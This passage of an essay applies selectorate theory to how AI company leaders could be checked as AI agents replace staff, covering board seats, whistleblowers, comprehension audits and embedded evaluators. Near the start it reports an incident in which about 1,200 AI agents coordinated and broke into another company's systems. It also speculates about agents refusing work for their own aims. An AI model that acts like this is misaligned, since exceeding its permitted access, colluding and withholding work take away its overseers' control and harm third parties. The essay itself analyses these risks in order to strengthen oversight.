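But staff have mostly objected to things that were legal. Google's contracts for Project Maven and Project Nimbus were lawful, and so was the decision to dismiss Altman. Law-abiding agents would have worked on both contracts and taken instructions from the board's new chief executive. They would protect directors and shareholders from a chief executive who breaks the rules, which again strengthens formal control, but they would not refuse a legal project on ethical grounds, as an engineer might. Davidson and his co-authors describe a fictional company where engineers ask for ethical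 limits beyond the law and managers persuade the company that these would harm productivity. They also admit that a powerful leader might remove the safeguards later.

The agents might also refuse for reasons of their own. According to *Machine organizations*, employees hold the vast majority of the power at OpenAI because they can stop working at any time, and automation would transfer that power to the model rather than to the chief executive. The post's claim about employees is too strong, because AI companies have often ignored them when a large contract was at stake. Its claim about models is speculative but has some support. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work separately on security tests, coordinated and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Coordination is the hardest part of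 refusing together for human staff. However, the agents were not withholding work to get something from OpenAI, which hold-up power would require.

Selectorate theory predicts little about AI agents that replace staff, because it is about people whom a leader can reward. An agent that wants nothing is more like equipment, and adds to the leader's resources (R) without joining the winning coalition (W). If an agent had its own aims, nobody knows what would count as a private good for it, or whether it would care about keeping its place in the coalition under the next leader.

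Even counting the agents would be difficult, because ten thousand copies of one model may all react to an order in the same way. A leader would then gain nothing by replacing one copy with another. The size of her selectorate would be the number of different models that could do the work, which is one at a company that uses only its own best model.

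## Proposals to keep AI company leaders dependent on other people, 2025 to 2026

A chief executive whose AI agents follow every instruction has one less reason to keep other people on her side. Researchers and investors have proposed rules that would give people some power over her even if she no longer needed their work. Selectorate theory offers a practical way to judge these proposals, although none of them comes from it. For each rule, one can ask whom it adds to the winning coalition, what that person can withhold, and whether the leader can remove or reward them.

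| Proposal | Who gains influence | What they can withhold | How the leader can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-elected directors | Employees' representatives | A vote on the leader's job | Choose whom to hire, or do the directors favours |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees who know of a danger | Their silence | Let fewer people know |
| Required human approval | Named officials | A signature | Appoint friends, unless someone else appoints |
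| Comprehension audits | Outside auditors | A passing grade | End the audits, if they are voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside researchers | A favourable report | Limit access, redact, or not renew |
| AI that obeys law and company rules | Whoever writes the rules | The AI's help in breaking them | Change the rules or retrain the AI |
| Shared access to strong models | Directors, evaluators, governments | Their ignorance of what the models can do | Keep a better model back |

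Only the directors would join the winning coalition in the strict sense, because only they could vote on the leader's job.

### Directors elected by staff

A venture capitalist writing for Brookings in early 2025 suggested that AI researchers use the bargaining power their scarcity gives them to win a board seat for someone they elect. The researchers could also ask for a works council, a staff body that advises executives.

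Adding only one seat to Anthropic's board might make Dario Amodei more secure as leader. Dismissing him takes the votes of four of the seven directors, so he survives if four, himself included, support him. With eight directors, dismissal would take five votes, and he would still need only four supporters. Leaders in selectorate theory want this outcome, in which the pool of possible supporters grows but the number they need does not. He would need five supporters only if the board grew to nine.

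The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI in November 2023. With one staff-elected director, the board would have had seven members, and the four who wanted Sam Altman out would still have been a majority. Two staff-elected directors could have prevented his removal. One could have told the other directors how the staff would react, although that director might also have warned Altman.

Germany has had staff on company boards for decades. In companies with more than 2,000 domestic employees, staff and unions fill half the seats on the supervisory board. On a board of 12, the first ballot to appoint or dismiss a manager requires eight votes, so the owners' six directors need two from the other side. If that ballot fails, a committee tries to mediate, and then seven votes are enough. If the second ballot also fails, the chair, whom the owners' side can choose alone, gets a second vote. The staff's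 directors can therefore delay a decision but cannot block it if the owners' directors all agree.

The staff's representatives have much more power when the owners disagree. In April 2015 Volkswagen's chairman, Ferdinand Piëch, turned against the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn. The staff's representatives and the state of Lower Saxony, a large shareholder, backed Winterkorn, and Piëch resigned. Winterkorn resigned five months later over the company's cheating on diesel emissions tests.

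Volkswagen also shows how a company can capture staff representatives. Its personnel chief, Peter Hartz, approved nearly €2 million in secret bonuses for Klaus Volkert, who headed the works council and sat on the supervisory board. The bonuses are a very clear example of private goods. A court convicted Hartz in 2007.

Economists disagree about what staff directors cost the owners. *Capital, Labor, and the Firm* (Gorton and Schmid, 2004) found that companies where staff had half the board seats traded at a discount of about 31% to those where staff had a third. But the companies where staff had half the seats are also larger, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) had a cleaner test, because a 1994 reform exempted small new stock corporations from giving staff a third of the seats but kept the rule for existing ones. It found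 that companies with staff directors invested more, with no clear effect on profits. This supports the Brookings writer's claim that sharing power need not slow a company down, at least where staff have a minority of seats. Neither study measured whether staff directors restrain a reckless chief executive.

The German rules would fail in an automated company because they depend on headcount. Below 2,000 employees, the staff's share of board seats falls from a half to a third, and companies with fewer than 500 employees generally need no staff directors. A leader who replaced her staff with AI agents would therefore also remove the staff directors. A rule for AI companies would need to fix the number of staff seats regardless of headcount, but those seats might then represent only 50 people, all of whom the leader had chosen to keep.

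Those 50 might also want something different from what the public wants. Employees with millions of dollars in stock have good reason to vote for a profitable release that puts outsiders at risk.

### Protection for whistleblowers

A whistleblower has no vote, but she can act without persuading hundreds of colleagues to resign with her. US law protects AI company employees for only some of the things they might report. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies, which now include Anthropic, when they report suspected fraud. It usually covers reports of a safety problem only if the company has misled someone about it.

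California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, goes further. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give their directors the reports it collects every quarter. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer with other duties who discovers a problem may have to rely on older, more general laws.

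Senator Chuck Grassley and members of both parties introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would have covered contractors and former employees too, and given reinstatement and double back pay to people who lost their jobs for reporting a danger.

Companies worry that such laws encourage leaks. California's law limits this risk because it does not protect employees who go to journalists. A 2016 federal law already lets people disclose trade secrets to the government in confidence to report a suspected violation of the law, but it does not help someone who wants to report a danger that breaks no law.

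Whistleblower laws work best before AI agents replace a company's staff, because they depend on people who witness abuse and can report it. Suppose each person who knows of a serious abuse has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is then almost 100% with 700 witnesses, 64% with 50 and 10% with five. If legal protection doubled each person's chance of reporting, the chance of a report with five witnesses would still be only 18%.

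### Human approval and human understanding

A more direct approach is to forbid certain decisions unless particular people agree. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) focuses on models that companies use internally before, or instead of, releasing them. It proposes an oversight board for decisions about internal use, a team to monitor that use, and rules on who may use the strongest systems.

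Their recommendations are for the companies, so a chief executive might well appoint the board that is supposed to check her. How much an approval rule limits her then depends on its details. If she needs only one of five officials to sign, she can ignore objections from the other four. If she needs all five, and a trust or foundation appoints them for fixed terms, each can stop her. But each can also demand favours in return for signing, and one absent official can hold up everyone's work. Companies could reduce the danger of delay by requiring several people to approve a release while letting any one of them shut a system down.

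Approval means little if the person who signs does not understand what she is approving. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says that he barely looks at raw code anymore. They propose to test whether staff still understand the research that AI does for them:

1. Auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study it without telling the people responsible.
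2. They call those people to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, soon enough that nobody has time to cram.
3. The staff explain how the work was designed, what it does and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer.
4. The auditors pass the work, pass it with conditions, or fail it.
5. After a failure, the company pauses the release of anything that depends on the work, including internal use, until the staff can show that they understand it. Repeated failures cost the unit its authority to release anything. Staff and managers can appeal, but the pause normally stays in force meanwhile.

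The staff need to understand the work only as a group. Nobody has to explain why a model behaves as it does, since the whole industry understands that poorly. If an expert leaves, staff who build on one of her important systems would have about two months to learn it.

These rules would make some human experts essential again, because a company that dismissed everyone who understood a system could no longer release it. They would also keep people at the company who can tell the board that something is wrong. But they would not give the experts a right to refuse. The chief executive could still staff a dangerous project with engineers who understand it well enough to pass the audit and don't object to it.

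If 25% of a company's work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. With four employees at each meeting, 17 audits a quarter would take about 100 hours of staff time, plus the auditors' much longer preparation. If only 5% of the work would fail, a 99% chance requires 90 audits. Random audits are better at detecting a general decline than a single concealed project. If the company had 1,000 pieces of work, 17 audits would have a 1.7% chance of including a particular one. Auditors who follow warning signs should do better.

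Bodkin and colleagues make the company's research leaders responsible for enforcing a pause and have the auditors monitor whether they do. A chief executive racing competitors would be tempted to declare an exception, so the auditors would need to report to somebody with authority over her.

### Evaluators with inside access

Outside evaluators used to test mostly finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give evaluators ongoing "employee-like" access, and Altman promised the same.

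Anthropic started in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the access for METR, whose team of six can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessors. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The published terms differ considerably:

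| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto over risk findings | Two reports | Its own report, but nothing on internal-only models |
| What the company can redact | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
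| Right to discuss redactions | Can disclose them and say whether its findings depended on them | Can explain how they affect its conclusions | Can say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publishing their reports. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A short delay is reasonable when a report describes a security hole that others could exploit, but a long one could keep bad news from the board or the public until after a release.

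The right to redact can matter more than a veto. METR staff had weaker rights when they wrote Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which relied on a single document from Anthropic. Anthropic could have blocked that review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing. It later made heavy cuts to METR's November assessment of its research, which drew on much more sensitive material, and said that what it cut could help other developers. Deeper access lets evaluators learn more, but it also gives the company more reason to redact what they publish.

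OpenAI's evaluators have less access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators establish it independently. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise.

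These limits matter because evaluators could partly replace the senior employees who kept OpenAI's directors informed in 2023, but only if they can speak freely to those who remain.

Evaluators cannot dismiss anyone, so they gain influence when their findings reach someone who can act. Transluce has an advantage here. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its full, unredacted findings will go to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Sometimes a finding is enough by itself. METR found in 2026 that OpenAI was not monitoring its runs of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models, which was a smaller concession than cancelling a product would have been.

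The leader can also reward evaluators or get rid of them. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI decides whether it gets more access, and the two hope to agree on a larger project in 2027. AI companies have given METR free use of their models, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's need for good relations with them affected the exercise's design. According to a press report that Mowshowitz relays, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. A company that can offer to buy its assessor can hand out private goods far larger than board fees. OpenAI's protocols do include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

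Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and the lack of a veto answers part of the criticism. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, while Anthropic can still revoke METR's authority.

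### Whom AI systems obey

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems themselves to limit what a leader can do. Their report for Forethought recommends that each model's specification, the document describing how it should behave, require it to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone get around security or build a secret loyalty into a model. Several independent groups would test whether the model complies. Auditors would check the model, its training data and its training code for hidden loyalties, and the company's security would have to withstand its own senior executives.

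Such a model would prevent the leader from using some of their resources to break the rules. Power would then shift to the people who write the specification, so the right to change it needs as much protection as the right to appoint directors. Requiring AI to obey company rules over one executive's orders would help a board control a hired chief executive, but it would help much less at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg can replace the directors who approve the rules.

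Forethought also recommends that companies share strong capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has sole access to them. A chief executive would find it harder to outmanoeuvre directors and evaluators who could use the same models. But each additional user is another possible source of leaks. A company can reduce that risk by letting outsiders use a model on its own servers instead of giving them a copy, but it can then also cut off their access.

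### Who could impose the rules, and when

Selectorate theory gives little reason to expect leaders to accept checks on their power voluntarily, since they prefer a small coalition and supporters they can replace. The evaluator programmes are consistent with this, as both companies admitted outsiders who can embarrass a chief executive but can't remove him, and neither gave staff a seat on the board. Still, Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's risk findings though no law required it to. Companies may accept such checks to win public trust or avoid stricter rules.

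The people who could impose a rule differ by company. OpenAI's foundation could put staff-elected directors on the commercial board or require comprehension audits. At Anthropic, the trust could fill one of its own seats with a candidate the staff chose. At Meta and SpaceX, nobody inside the company can impose anything on the founder, so a rule would have to come from legislators, regulators or large customers. Congress could require staff directors, but Senator Elizabeth Warren's 2018 bill to let employees elect at least 40% of the directors of very large companies never passed.

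Governments could make audits and evaluations compulsory, and Forethought suggests doing this through purchasing contracts as well as legislation. But officials have their own interests, and in February 2026 the US defence department used its buying power to demand fewer limits on what it could do with AI.

Outsiders have the most influence when a company needs something from them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware won conditions from OpenAI in 2025 because it wanted to restructure. Investors could have asked for similar conditions before Anthropic's listing, but they lost that leverage when they bought the shares. Staff will also lose bargaining power if agents learn to do their work, so those who want a say in how their company is run in 2030 should ask for it while they are still hard to replace.

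A rule's strength also depends on who can repeal it. Google's employees won a promise about weapons in 2018, and the company dropped it in 2025 without needing their consent. A seat written into the company's charter that only a staff vote could abolish would be harder to take away, as long as the company still had enough staff to hold the vote.
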